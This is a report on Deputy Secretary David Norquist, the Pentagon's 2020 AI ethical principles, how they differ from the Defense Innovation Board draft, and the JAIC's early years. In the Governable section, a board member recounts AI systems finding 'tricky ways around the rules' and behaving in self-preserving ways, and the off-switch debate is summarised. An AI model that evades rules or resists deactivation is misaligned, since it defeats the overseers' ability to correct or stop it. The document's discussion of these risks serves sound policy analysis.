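# David Norquist at the Pentagon and the 2020 Defense Department AI ethical principles

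## What power did David Norquist have over military AI, and how did he use it?

David L. Norquist, a finance official, served as US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking post at the Pentagon, from July 31, 2019, to February 8, 2021. Seven months into his term, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

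Norquist had a large say over the Defense Department's money and internal organization, which gave him indirect influence over military AI. He did not lead the Defense Innovation Board (DIB) or the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The DIB, an independent advisory committee of technology executives and academics, proposed AI principles in 2019 but had no power to set policy. The Pentagon set up the JAIC in 2018 to speed the adoption of AI across the military and disestablished it in 2022.

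### The deputy's levers

Section 132 of title 10 of the US Code lets the deputy act for the Secretary on any matter unless the law, the President or the Secretary has ruled it out. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. David Norquist* (2019), a questionnaire he answered in writing before his confirmation, opens with that provision. Under another statute, the deputy is the department's chief operating officer and is therefore responsible for how well the department manages itself.

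The deputy secretary's strongest influence over AI is through the budget. Each military service draws up its own spending plan. The deputy reviews the plans together, checks them against the Secretary's strategy and recommends trade-offs between them. Norquist wrote in his answers that in April 2019 he had signed the planning guidance for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, which set the direction for that round of budgets. He and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also co-chaired the Deputy's Management Action Group, where civilian and military leaders settle major questions about programs and resources.

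A deputy can also order a review of an office's spending, or sign a memo that moves duties from one official to another. Such a memo can change whom an office reports to, which matters for a young organization like the JAIC. In March 2019, the JAIC's director worked within the office of the department's chief information officer (CIO), according to the witness list in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019). The CIO was therefore between the JAIC and the deputy in the reporting line.

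All of this power comes from the Secretary. Norquist accepted this at his confirmation hearing, where he described the deputy's role as supporting the Secretary in carrying out his vision (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Conduct a Confirmation Hearing on the Expected Nomination*, 2019). Credit is therefore hard to assign, because Norquist may have signed memos that carried out someone else's decisions and run meetings that produced decisions issued in the Secretary's name.

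### From budget analyst to acting Secretary

Norquist started in 1989 as a program and budget analyst for the Army, later worked for the House subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill, and was the first Senate-confirmed chief financial officer of the Department of Homeland Security. In June 2017 he became the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, and ran the first financial audit of the whole department, which ended in November 2018. The department did not pass, but the audit gave it far better data about its property and transactions. Norquist later told the Senate that such data, combined with AI, was helping with aircraft maintenance.

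On January 1, 2019, Norquist took over the duties of deputy secretary of defense while still comptroller. The Senate confirmed him as deputy on July 30. He served most of his term under Secretary Mark Esper, but the Pentagon's top leadership changed often in these two years.

| Period | Secretary of Defense | Deputy Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2019 | Patrick Shanahan (acting) | Norquist (acting) |
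| June to July 23, 2019 | Mark Esper, then Richard Spencer (both acting) | Norquist (acting) |
| July 23, 2019, to November 2020 | Mark Esper | Norquist (in office from July 31, 2019) |
| November 2020 to January 20, 2021 | Christopher Miller (acting) | Norquist |
| January 20 to 22, 2021 | Norquist (acting) | Norquist |
| From January 22, 2021 | Lloyd Austin | Norquist until February 8, then Kathleen Hicks |

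Two officials named Shanahan are easily confused. Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, preceded Norquist as Deputy Secretary and then became acting Secretary. Lt. Gen. John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan, an Air Force officer, directed the JAIC.

### What he told the Senate about AI

Shortly before the Senate took up his nomination, Norquist signed the foreword to the Defense Department's Digital Modernization Strategy as the official performing the deputy secretary's duties. The department released the strategy on July 12, 2019, according to *DOD Releases Digital Modernization Strategy* (Department of Defense, 2019). In the foreword, as quoted by Brody in *Pentagon Unveils Digital Modernization Strategy*, he named AI as one of four areas of work, along with cloud computing, cybersecurity, and command, control and communications.

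When asked at the July 24 hearing about the gap in capabilities with China and Russia, Norquist said it was most noticeable in hypersonic weapons, AI and cyber threats. FedScoop's *DOD deputy secretary nominee Norquist loves AI, just like Secretary Esper* concluded from the hearing that AI was a top technology priority for both Norquist and Esper.

His most interesting remark came in an exchange with Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat. AI, he said, is different from the other new technologies because its potential benefit is "less clear." A department that fields a hypersonic missile knows what it is going to get. AI might change a lot about how the military uses drones and other equipment, but nobody could yet tell how much, and for Norquist that put the emphasis on analysis, research and prototypes. This is how a budget official sees AI, as an investment with an uncertain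 return. He had earlier told the chairman that the 2020 budget request included an extra $32 million for the department's weak analytical capability. (Military Times (2019) reported a $32 billion increase for research and development. The transcript has $32 million, and for analysis.)

Norquist described mostly unglamorous uses of AI. When Senator Thom Tillis asked how he was using analytics to manage the department, he replied that the audit had forced it to build tools that showed individual transactions, where managers had once seen only totals. He said this data, combined with some AI, was already helping with maintenance of the F-18 fighter, and he hoped to extend the method across readiness and logistics. Military Times named the F-35 instead of the F-18, but the F-35 came up in a different exchange. Senator Mike Rounds complained that missing spare parts had kept F-35s from flying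 nearly 30 percent of the time, and he also raised the F-18's troubles. In a longer answer about stable budgets, 3D printing and inexperienced mechanics, Norquist said the department was looking at AI to predict which parts it would need. So he did connect AI with the F-35's problems, but only as a plan.

He mentioned the JAIC once, when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked how he would work with private companies on AI. He pointed to a project in which the center was using AI to find people in disaster-area video faster than a human viewer could, and he promised more pilots of that kind.

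Norquist's written answers to 79 questions mention AI only in passing, mainly in a warning that the 2018 National Defense Strategy would suffer without money for AI and other emerging technologies, and in lists of research priorities. He did not discuss the ethics of AI in those answers or at the hearing, and no senator asked him to.

### The Defense-Wide Review

On August 2, 2019, within days of taking office, he signed a memo ordering a "comprehensive zero-based review" of the Pentagon's defense-wide organizations, the agencies and staffs outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. The review gave him a chance to move money. Most government budgets start from last year's figure and adjust it, but in a zero-based review an office must justify everything it spends, including on old programs. According to *Understanding DoD’s Defense-Wide Zero-Based Review*, published by the Center for Strategic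 and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the model was "Night Court," a line-by-line examination of Army programs that Esper had overseen as Army Secretary.

The work began on Saturday, August 10, with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Over the next four months Esper, Norquist or both hosted 21 sessions, covering $99 billion of spending by roughly 50 organizations. According to the Department of Defense's report to Congress, *FY2021 Defense Wide Review* (2020), a well-run program could still lose its money if the same dollar would buy more military capability elsewhere. The department did not have time for a full bottom-up review and put that off until later in 2020.

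The savings came to just over $5 billion for fiscal year 2021, which Esper put at 5.7 percent of the defense-wide budget. (A table in the same report lists $5.7 billion out of $99.1 billion, or 5.8 percent.) Nearly half, $2.7 billion, came from a group of warfighting and support organizations, mainly through cuts to older missions. Another $1.2 billion came from personnel and benefits. The department also transferred activities worth about $2 billion to the military services and counted these transfers separately from the savings.

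CSIS had warned at the outset that any savings would be "on the margins," because these agencies provide services that the armed forces would otherwise have to buy or perform themselves. A cut of under 6 percent fits that forecast fairly well.

The department listed seven areas that gained from the savings: nuclear modernization, space, missile defense, hypersonic weapons, AI, 5G communications and the readiness of rapid-response forces. It told Congress that the review had "significantly accelerated investment" in AI, and that the money would speed up applications for maneuver, logistics and business automation, health analysis and the processing of intelligence data. The report has no dollar figure for AI. The review also took $0.8 billion out of defense-wide research accounts. These include the accounts of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a major funder of AI research, but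 the published totals do not show whether AI projects lost money.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined $37 billion that the Pentagon said it had saved through reforms and the Defense-Wide Review. GAO found most of the savings in budget documents, but judged that the department had not always documented them well and that some did not meet the department's own definition of reform. GAO later explained that, in one initiative, the department had counted money from construction projects it had only delayed.

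Sources differ on who deserves credit for the review. CSIS described Norquist as its leader, based on the August memo. Inside Defense reported that Esper had directed the review and that Norquist had signed the document. Esper announced on Twitter that he was "kicking off" the effort (Jane's, 2019), and the department's report to Congress called it an initiative "personally led" by the Secretary. Most likely, Esper brought the idea with him from the Army and Norquist, who knew the accounts better than almost anyone, carried it out. But no public document distinguishes Norquist's choices from Esper's, and none shows that Norquist put AI on the list.

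### Data strategy and the last memos

Norquist also signed a document much more closely related to AI, the Pentagon's first data strategy for the whole department. Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) reports that the Pentagon published the 11-page strategy that October. In mid-February 2020, about a week before the department adopted the ethical principles, Norquist and the CIO, Dana Deasy, had met data analytics experts from industry. DefenceTalk's *DoD Moves to Use Data More Effectively in Decision-Making* (2020) quotes him calling better use of data "the core of what we need to do" under the defense strategy.

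Norquist wrote in the strategy's foreword that AI and other new technologies would succeed only with a secure supply of data, and told the department's leaders to "treat data as a weapon system." The body of the strategy deals more with AI than the foreword does. It describes training data and the models built on it as what will increasingly be the department's most valuable digital assets, and makes the Chief Data Officer responsible for creating rules to manage them. One principle, on data ethics, quotes the AI ethics guidance that Esper had issued on February 21, 2020, and another calls for care about unintended bias.

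This is Norquist's closest link to the ethical principles, and it is a weak one. The guidance came from the Secretary. Work on the strategy was also under way before Norquist's confirmation. MeriTalk reported that Michael Conlin, an earlier Chief Data Officer, was already describing it in May 2019. Norquist endorsed the strategy, and his backing probably helped it with the rest of the department, but nothing in it identifies him as the author of the passages on ethics or AI.

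In January 2021, Norquist reassigned the duties of the Chief Management Officer, the Pentagon's third-ranking job, which Congress had just abolished. Those duties had included responsibility for the department's shared business data. His memo of January 11, the Department of Defense's *Disestablishment of the Chief Management Officer of the DoD* (2021), consolidated the Chief Data Officer's organization with the Chief Information Officer's. It moved data analytics to the comptroller, along with Advana, an analytics tool whose development he linked to the audit. The office that assesses the cost of programs was to expand its independent analysis.

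It is doubtful that much changed on the data side. The Chief Data Officer already reported to the CIO, according to Defense One's *DOD outlines breakup of chief management office*, and Norquist was following a provision that Congress had passed a year earlier. The transfer of Advana looks more like his own preference, since it left his old office in charge of a tool that had developed alongside his audit. Defense One also described a second memo of the same date, on intelligence oversight and administration, and listed no change to the JAIC in either memo. The center's move to report directly to the deputy was separate.

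Norquist left the Pentagon four weeks later. Since May 2022 he has been president and chief executive of the National Defense Industrial Association, an industry group whose members include companies that sell to the Pentagon. His statements on AI policy in that role reflect those companies' interests as well as his experience in government.

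## What did the Defense Innovation Board propose in 2019, and what did the Pentagon adopt in 2020?

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed five ethical principles for military AI and twelve steps to support them. The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. It kept all five names but rewrote the text under each, widening some duties and weakening others. For example, the adopted text no longer makes anyone responsible for the "outcomes" of an AI system.

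### Project Maven and the 15-month study

Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis asked the board in July 2018 to start work on AI principles, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018). Google, an important partner for the Pentagon, was then leaving Project Maven, a military program that uses algorithms to interpret aerial images from conflict zones, after its employees protested. C4ISRNET discussed Google's departure when it reported on the new ethics work that month. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), the Pentagon also hoped the principles would help win over Silicon Valley.

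Maven was probably one of several causes of the principles. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who had headed Maven before he ran the JAIC, said that Maven might have gone differently if the principles had existed three years earlier, but that the department would have written them "regardless of the angst in the tech industry," according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. Congress had given the department another reason in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which made the official who coordinates military AI responsible for developing ethical policies. The board described its study as support for that duty.

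The board's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the job to its science and technology subcommittee. Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the board for the project, wrote the long supporting document with the subcommittee's members. They planned an expert roundtable and a public hearing at each of three universities: Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. But a government shutdown in January 2019 closed the office that publishes notices of such hearings, so the board had to cancel the Harvard hearing and held only the roundtable there.

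The board also held a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise to test the draft against realistic policy scenarios and current intelligence about AI in warfare. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined it. In all, the board heard from more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments, according to its main report, *AI Principles*.

The roundtables included people with little sympathy for the Pentagon's plans, such as Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who later criticized the result. The board noted that taking part did not mean endorsing the principles.

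The members cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. They approved the five unanimously at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'" of whether people must always be able to shut an AI system down.

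### Who adopted them

Esper signed the memo adopting the principles, and the Pentagon released it on February 24, 2020, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good not evil* (2020). Shanahan and Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, announced the decision to reporters that day. Norquist does not appear in the Defense Department's official release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, or in its news story about the briefing. In the release, Schmidt praised Esper, Deasy and Shanahan.

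A week earlier, *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI* (Tucker, 2020) cited unnamed officials as saying that the policy would follow the board's draft closely, and it broadly did. *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, in Air Force Times, reported Shanahan as saying that lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the department's language, and that the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the draft. He specifically defended a change to the traceable principle. Published accounts of the briefing give no specific reasons for the other changes, so we can judge their effect only from the wording.

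In all five principles, the department changed the board's "should" to "will." This is partly because an advisory committee can only recommend, but the new wording also turned goals into commitments.

### Responsible

The Defense Innovation Board wanted people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. The supporting document to its *AI Principles* argues that only people can be held responsible for what an AI system does, because the system is a tool without legal or moral agency.

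It divides their responsibility into three layers. Before a system reaches the field, the officials who oversee its design, purchase, testing and training are responsible for it. During fighting, commanders and operators are responsible for how they use it, but only if they have training and know how the system behaves. Afterward, the military can hold people to account for violations of the law of war, and the United States itself is responsible for wrongful acts under international law. The board also worried that protecting some contractors from liability for harm to third parties, as the government does, might encourage them to take more risks with AI.

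In the adopted text, the department changed "human beings" to "DoD personnel." This clarifies whom the department can hold to account, but it leaves out the contractors the board had worried about. The department also added "and care" after "judgment," which widens the duty slightly.

Removing "outcomes" probably weakened the principles more than any other change. A commander who is responsible for using a system will usually have to answer for the results as well, and the law of war still applies. But the people who design and buy systems are further from the results, and they could now argue that their duty ended with careful development, even if the system later did harm.

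### Equitable

Under the board's second principle, the department would take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. AI researchers usually call this fairness, but the board avoided the word because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage in combat, large enough to deter an enemy from starting a fight.

The board expected the principle to matter most away from the battlefield, for instance in software that helps choose whom to promote. A system trained on past decisions can repeat any bias in them. As a warning, the supporting document describes an Idaho court case about a formula that allocated disability benefits. The formula used flawed data, contained statistical errors, and treated some groups worse than others. The board wanted service members to be able to dispute evaluations of them made by personnel software.

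It did not consider all bias bad. A targeting system, it wrote, should be biased toward hitting enemy combatants and away from harming civilians.

The adopted principle commits the department to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities." "Minimize" is weaker than "avoid," since it allows for some remaining bias. It is also more realistic, because the board had written in a footnote that every system has some bias built in. The adopted text drops the condition that the bias must harm people, which widens the duty to include, for example, bias that only sends spare parts to the wrong base. But the change also removed the text's only statement of why bias matters. Omitting the phrase "combat or non-combat" makes no practical difference, because the release applies all five principles to both.

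### Traceable

The board wanted the department's AI engineering to be advanced enough for technical experts to understand how its systems work and how they were built. The experts would need methods, data sources and design documents they could audit.

The supporting document has practical suggestions. Developers could attach a datasheet to each dataset, recording who collected the data, when, from what population and for what purpose. After deployment, the department could log who uses a system and why, which would help it catch uses the system wasn't designed for. It could periodically test the system with made-up cases to check for bias or brittleness. It could also review the system's performance after each mission, although small devices in the field may not have room to store the data.

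The final text replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel." Shanahan cited this as a place where the Pentagon had gone further than the board. He has a good case, since the people who must understand a system can now include commanders and operators. But the principle does not define "relevant," so a program office could read the word narrowly.

Another change, which Shanahan apparently did not mention, looks like an improvement. The adopted sentence is about how the department develops and deploys its AI capabilities, so it is easier to apply to a particular system than the board's sentence, which was about the general state of the department's "AI engineering discipline."

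### Reliable

Under the board's fourth principle, each AI system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use," and the department should test the system's safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as the system exists.

The supporting document explains that ordinary military testing does not work well for systems that keep learning after deployment, because they change after they pass the test. A system that makes predictions may have no correct answers to compare them with. Several AI systems working together can fail in ways that none of them would alone, and the board admitted that testing all the combinations might be impossible. It wanted more testing for systems with higher stakes, and the most for those on which lives depend.

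The Pentagon replaced the board's word "robustness" with "effectiveness." A system can be effective, in that it does its job, without being robust enough to keep doing it when conditions change or an enemy tampers with its inputs. The text still includes "safety" and "security," which partly cover robustness, but on balance the change weakens the principle.

"Domain of use" became "uses." The change may be only stylistic, but it could matter because a domain naturally includes conditions such as terrain and weather, while a use can be just a task.

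### Governable

The board assumed that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It wanted systems that could detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and it wanted "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of any that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior."

The supporting document recommends that designers list the ways a system could fail and build it so that operators can interrupt it safely. Where the risk is high, the system should detect when it has moved outside the conditions it was built for, and then stop or refer the matter to a person. The board was also concerned that if two countries' AI systems react to each other faster than leaders can, a crisis may grow before anyone can calm it. It compared possible safeguards to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices hit a set limit.

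At the October meeting, board member Danny Hillis argued for a reliable off switch. He said AI systems he had built had found "very tricky ways around the rules" and that some of their behavior was self-preserving. Fellow member Milo Medin said the switch could be a separate piece of hardware that supervises the software. In a footnote, the board raised the practical objection that the military already has weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain it. The board compromised on the wording "human or automated."

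The Pentagon then dropped the words "human or automated" and required only "the ability to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system. Air Force Times expected this change to be contentious. Its legal effect looks small, because an automatic switch alone would already have satisfied the board's version, but it removed the principle's only reference to human control. The Pentagon also dropped "escalatory." This removed a reminder about runaway crises but did not narrow the rule, since "or other behavior" already covered everything. Finally, it replaced "unintended harm or disruption" with the slightly broader "unintended consequences."

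### An invented example

Suppose the Pentagon has software that finds vehicles in aerial images. Its developers tested it over desert, where it finds 95 percent of vehicles, but over forest it finds only 70 percent. A commander now wants to use it over forest.

| Principle | What it would require first | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Department personnel judge whether to use the software over forest, and answer for that use | Who decides, and how many images an analyst must check |
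| Equitable | Developers look for unintended patterns in the errors, such as mistaking farm trucks for military ones, and reduce them | How much bias may remain |
| Traceable | The right people can find out that the tests covered only desert | Whether the pilot or the analyst is among the "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | The department defines the new use and tests the software for it | What score is good enough |
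| Governable | Someone or something can detect poor performance and turn the software off | Who turns it off, and after how many errors |

The reliable principle is the most relevant one here, and the change from "domain of use" to "uses" affects how it applies. Forest is plainly outside the tested domain under the board's wording, but under the adopted wording an official could argue that "finding vehicles from the air" is a single use and that the software has already passed its test.

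Even after new tests, none of the principles would determine whether 70 percent is acceptable. It might be fine for a rescue team that wants extra help and already has people checking every image, but it would be dangerous if a commander took an empty result as proof that no vehicles were hidden under the trees. The figure also doesn't account for false alarms, which matter more if the next step is an attack.

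### The law of war and Directive 3000.09

The principles supplement existing law. Board members said they had tried to cover only new questions that the department's existing ethics rules might miss, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). Those rules are based on the Constitution, the laws governing the military, treaties and the law of war.

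The five basic principles of the law of war are military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honor. Distinction obliges armed forces to tell combatants from civilians. The Pentagon holds that these duties fall on people, never on weapons. Even if the vehicle detector were perfect, a commander would still have to decide whether a truck was a lawful target and whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians nearby. The department must also review any weapon that includes AI to make sure it is not indiscriminate or designed to cause unnecessary suffering.

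Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, covers autonomy in weapons, which the Defense Innovation Board distinguished from AI. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own once someone has switched it on, a definition the board quoted in its report. The Pentagon's law of war manual treats a mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, though a mine needs no AI. AI software that recommends officers for promotion falls under the principles but not the directive, because it has nothing to do with weapons. The vehicle detector also falls under the principles alone as long as it only helps analysts. If a drone fired at whatever the detector found, with no further human decision, the directive would apply as well.

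News reports sometimes overstated the directive. In a story PBS published as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, the Associated Press wrote that the directive required humans to be in control of automated weapons. The 2012 text, as the board quoted it, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The board took the word "appropriate" from that passage. Shanahan said in February 2020 that carrying out the new principles might mean rewriting the directive.

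### The twelve recommendations

The board added twelve recommendations, which it meant to be useful whatever principles the department chose. In one, it asked the Deputy Secretary of Defense, by then Norquist, to set up a senior committee that would report to him, oversee the department's AI strategy, and make sure its AI projects were consistent with the principles. This would have given the deputy a direct role in AI ethics, which the adopted principles do not.

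Four went to the JAIC:

- advise the Secretary on how to make the principles lasting policy;
- sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that mature, low-risk tools could move quickly and riskier ones would get more scrutiny;
- assess how well the department was applying the principles;
- hold an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness.

Another four recommendations went mainly to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which was to build up AI engineering as a profession, fund work on making AI results reproducible, develop reliability benchmarks and start a university research program on AI safety. The board asked the developmental testing office to improve its methods for AI, and asked the policy staff and the Office of Net Assessment to study how AI affects deterrence and escalation. The last recommendation, on training, was for every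 part of the department.

### Vagueness and enforcement

Suchman, who had attended one of the roundtables, told the Associated Press that she feared the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project." She said the word "appropriate" is "open to a lot of interpretations." The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) made a similar complaint and noted that there was little detail about the battlefield.

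The board had already answered this in its supporting document by quoting a statement that American diplomats made in 2016, when they defended the same word in international talks on autonomous weapons. They said the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon's function, how the operator interacts with it, how close civilians are and what risks the mission involves. Shanahan answered that technology changes and that the last thing the department wanted was to "put handcuffs" on itself.

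This is a good argument against one fixed rule for every system, but it does not explain why the principles lack a method for deciding individual cases. The diplomats' list of factors could have been the start of such a method, but neither the board nor the Pentagon included it in the text.

The principles were weaker on enforcement. Officials said the department would not field systems that failed to meet them, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). They also admitted that they still had to work out who would be responsible at each stage, from writing the software to using it. When a Breaking Defense reporter called the principles vague and asked when detailed guidance would come, Deasy replied that signing the memo had been "Step 1" and that the department was now on "Step 2," which was explaining what the memo meant.

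Shanahan wanted to use "non-obligatory language" in contracts at first, asking companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said. An AI steering group would write the detailed guidance, but officials would not name its members or the person in charge of the work.

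## How did the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center grow, and how did it begin to apply the principles?

The JAIC started in June 2018 without staff, a budget or a place to work. By September 2020 it had more than 200 people and $268 million for the year. The Pentagon also assigned it to put the ethical principles into practice. By the time Norquist left in February 2021, the center had run a small training course, written the principles into one large contract and brought officials together to discuss policy, but the policy was still unfinished.

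### Money, staff and directors

Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary, ordered the JAIC's creation in a memo of June 27, 2018, and the office of the chief information officer set it up. Its first director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, arrived in December. According to a study by the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, he had a deputy and a small staff, mostly officers on six-month loans from their services (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

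Deasy's *DOD CIO Remarks at DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* (September 2020) gives the center's budget for its first two full fiscal years. Klare's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (2020) gives the figure for the third.

| Fiscal year | Money | What it covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $89 million | JAIC only | A small group, mostly on loan |
| 2020 | $268 million | JAIC only | 75 authorized positions; more than 200 people by September 2020 |
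| 2021 | $800 million (requested) | JAIC and Project Maven together | No comparable figure |

Klare's figure for the 2021 request combines the JAIC and Maven, so comparing it with the JAIC's $268 million would overstate the center's growth. The staff numbers are also hard to compare, because Deasy's 200 included contractors. Norquist presented the request in February 2020 and said the department would trim some existing weapons programs to pay for advanced systems, which fits the purpose of his budget review.

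Shanahan retired in mid-2020. Nand Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, became acting director in June. He had spent years at technology companies. Lt. Gen. Michael Groen succeeded him.

### What the center built

The JAIC organized its work into "mission initiatives," each a group of projects for one type of military need. Two of the first were disaster relief and predictive maintenance, which tries to identify parts that will soon fail. By July 2020 there were six, according to MeriTalk's *JAIC Missions Expand to Cyber, InfoOps, Acting Director Says*: joint warfighting, warfighter health, business processes, threat reduction and protection, logistics (which had absorbed predictive maintenance), and information warfare.

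Some of this work reached users. Deasy said that mechanics in an Army special operations aviation regiment were using a JAIC tool that models the health of Black Hawk helicopter engines. Other software checked thousands of administrative documents for consistency and compliance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the center and several companies built Project Salus, which helped National Guard teams deal with panic buying and supply problems. It went from idea to working code in weeks. Deasy gave no figures for breakdowns avoided or hours saved, so it is hard to tell how much these tools achieved.

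The center's other big project was the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform where developers across the department could find data and tools and then build, test and deliver AI software. It was meant to spare each office from building its own. The JAIC awarded an integration contract for it in August 2020. Munoz (2020) reported that a month later the platform was still an early prototype, though some internal customers had access.

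### RAND's assessment

In December 2018, Shanahan asked RAND to assess how well the department was positioned to use AI. Congress had required such a study in the defense authorization act for 2019. The RAND team held 59 interviews inside the department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. It also wrote six historical case studies and analyzed the department's AI investments in a nonpublic annex. The government interviews ended in August 2019, two months before the Defense Innovation Board approved its principles.

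The JAIC's mission was to spread AI across the department, but Tarraf and colleagues found that the department had not given it the visibility, authority or lasting budget commitments to do so. Other offices were supposed to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year with the JAIC, but the center could not redirect their money or stop a project that conflicted with the department's strategy. It could keep a list of projects, though this was difficult because the department had no agreed way to decide what counted as AI.

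The JAIC had sponsored the study, and its leaders might have welcomed this finding. The interviews also captured opinions more than results. But the center did lack budget authority, and RAND also criticized it for having no five-year plan with measurable goals.

RAND also concluded that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it would work safely, above all where a failure could kill people. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a system will work as intended, but this rarely works for large systems. They can run many simulations instead, but a simulation may leave out something that matters in the real world. With machine learning, they must also check the training data. Some people in industry suggested watching a system while it runs. That works only if someone notices the problem early, the damage is tolerable and the system can be switched off. RAND doubted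 that the military could count on all three.

Commercial software may also be designed for the wrong goal. Search products are usually designed for precision, meaning that most of what they return is relevant. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images needs recall, which means finding as many launchers as possible, even if that means some false alarms. A product could therefore score well on its maker's tests and still be a poor choice for the mission.

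The team recommended that every AI project have money for testing. It expected office uses of AI to be ready for wide adoption first, followed by mission support and then combat operations.

### The shift to warfighting

Within a year, the JAIC had moved toward combat. Mulchandani told reporters in July 2020 that the center was spending more on joint warfighting that fiscal year than on all its other missions combined, C4ISRNET reported. The center aimed to supply the AI for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across all the services in near real time. One project, with the Marine Corps and the Army, would sort incoming messages for the people who direct artillery and other fire support.

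In May the JAIC and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had given the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year order for this work, worth up to $800 million. The 2021 budget request was for the same amount, but the two are unrelated. Mulchandani said the order's ceiling exceeded the center's budget for the next few years and that the center would not spend the full amount. Two months later Deasy said the center planned to spend more than $1.6 billion "over the next few years." The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the plans had changed or the officials meant different periods.

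The new direction could still fit RAND's advice, which was to start investing in combat uses early, as long as the department tested carefully and did not expect quick results. Mulchandani described the first products as "cognitive assistance" that would help people handle too much information, and promised full human control of the flagship project, which he did not name. Even so, the shift made the principles more urgent, because an error in software that sorts requests for artillery fire can do far more harm than one in software that checks memos.

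### A direct line to the deputy

While the JAIC was part of the CIO's organization, Deasy could speak for its director on official business. In the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), for example, he replied as CIO to the auditors' recommendations for the center.

The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, wanted the center to report to the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary. Eric Schmidt, formerly of the Defense Innovation Board, chaired the commission. Congress adopted the proposal in section 232 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which it passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. From that day, the JAIC's director reported to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority." Under U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division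 A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), the arrangement would last two years, after which the Deputy Secretary could choose to continue it.

An earlier House draft, the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H R 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*, would have given the deputy principal responsibility for coordinating AI across the department. The final law let the Secretary choose the official for that role and changed only whom the JAIC's director reported to.

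Norquist left on February 8, so he supervised the center directly for less than six weeks. Congress and the commission had given him this role, and his successor, Kathleen Hicks, had far more time in it.

The law dealt with only part of the problem RAND had found. The JAIC now had direct access to the official who reviews the services' budgets, and Congress ordered the department to give the JAIC access to the services' data and AI models. The JAIC could also buy technology under its own authority, but U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808* limited new contracts under that authority to $75 million a year. The JAIC still had no power to stop another office's project.

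### First steps on the principles

Shanahan said that writing the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part would be understanding where to apply them. The department chose the JAIC to coordinate that work, according to the JAIC's *A Closer Look*. Shanahan hired Alka Patel, a lawyer who had run a center on risk and regulation at Carnegie Mellon University, to lead it.

In March 2020 her team started the Responsible AI Subcommittee, part of a department-wide working group on AI. About 50 people from all the department's major organizations met monthly to discuss policy and oversight, according to JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. This gave the military services a say in rules they would later have to follow, but the subcommittee published no rules in its first year.

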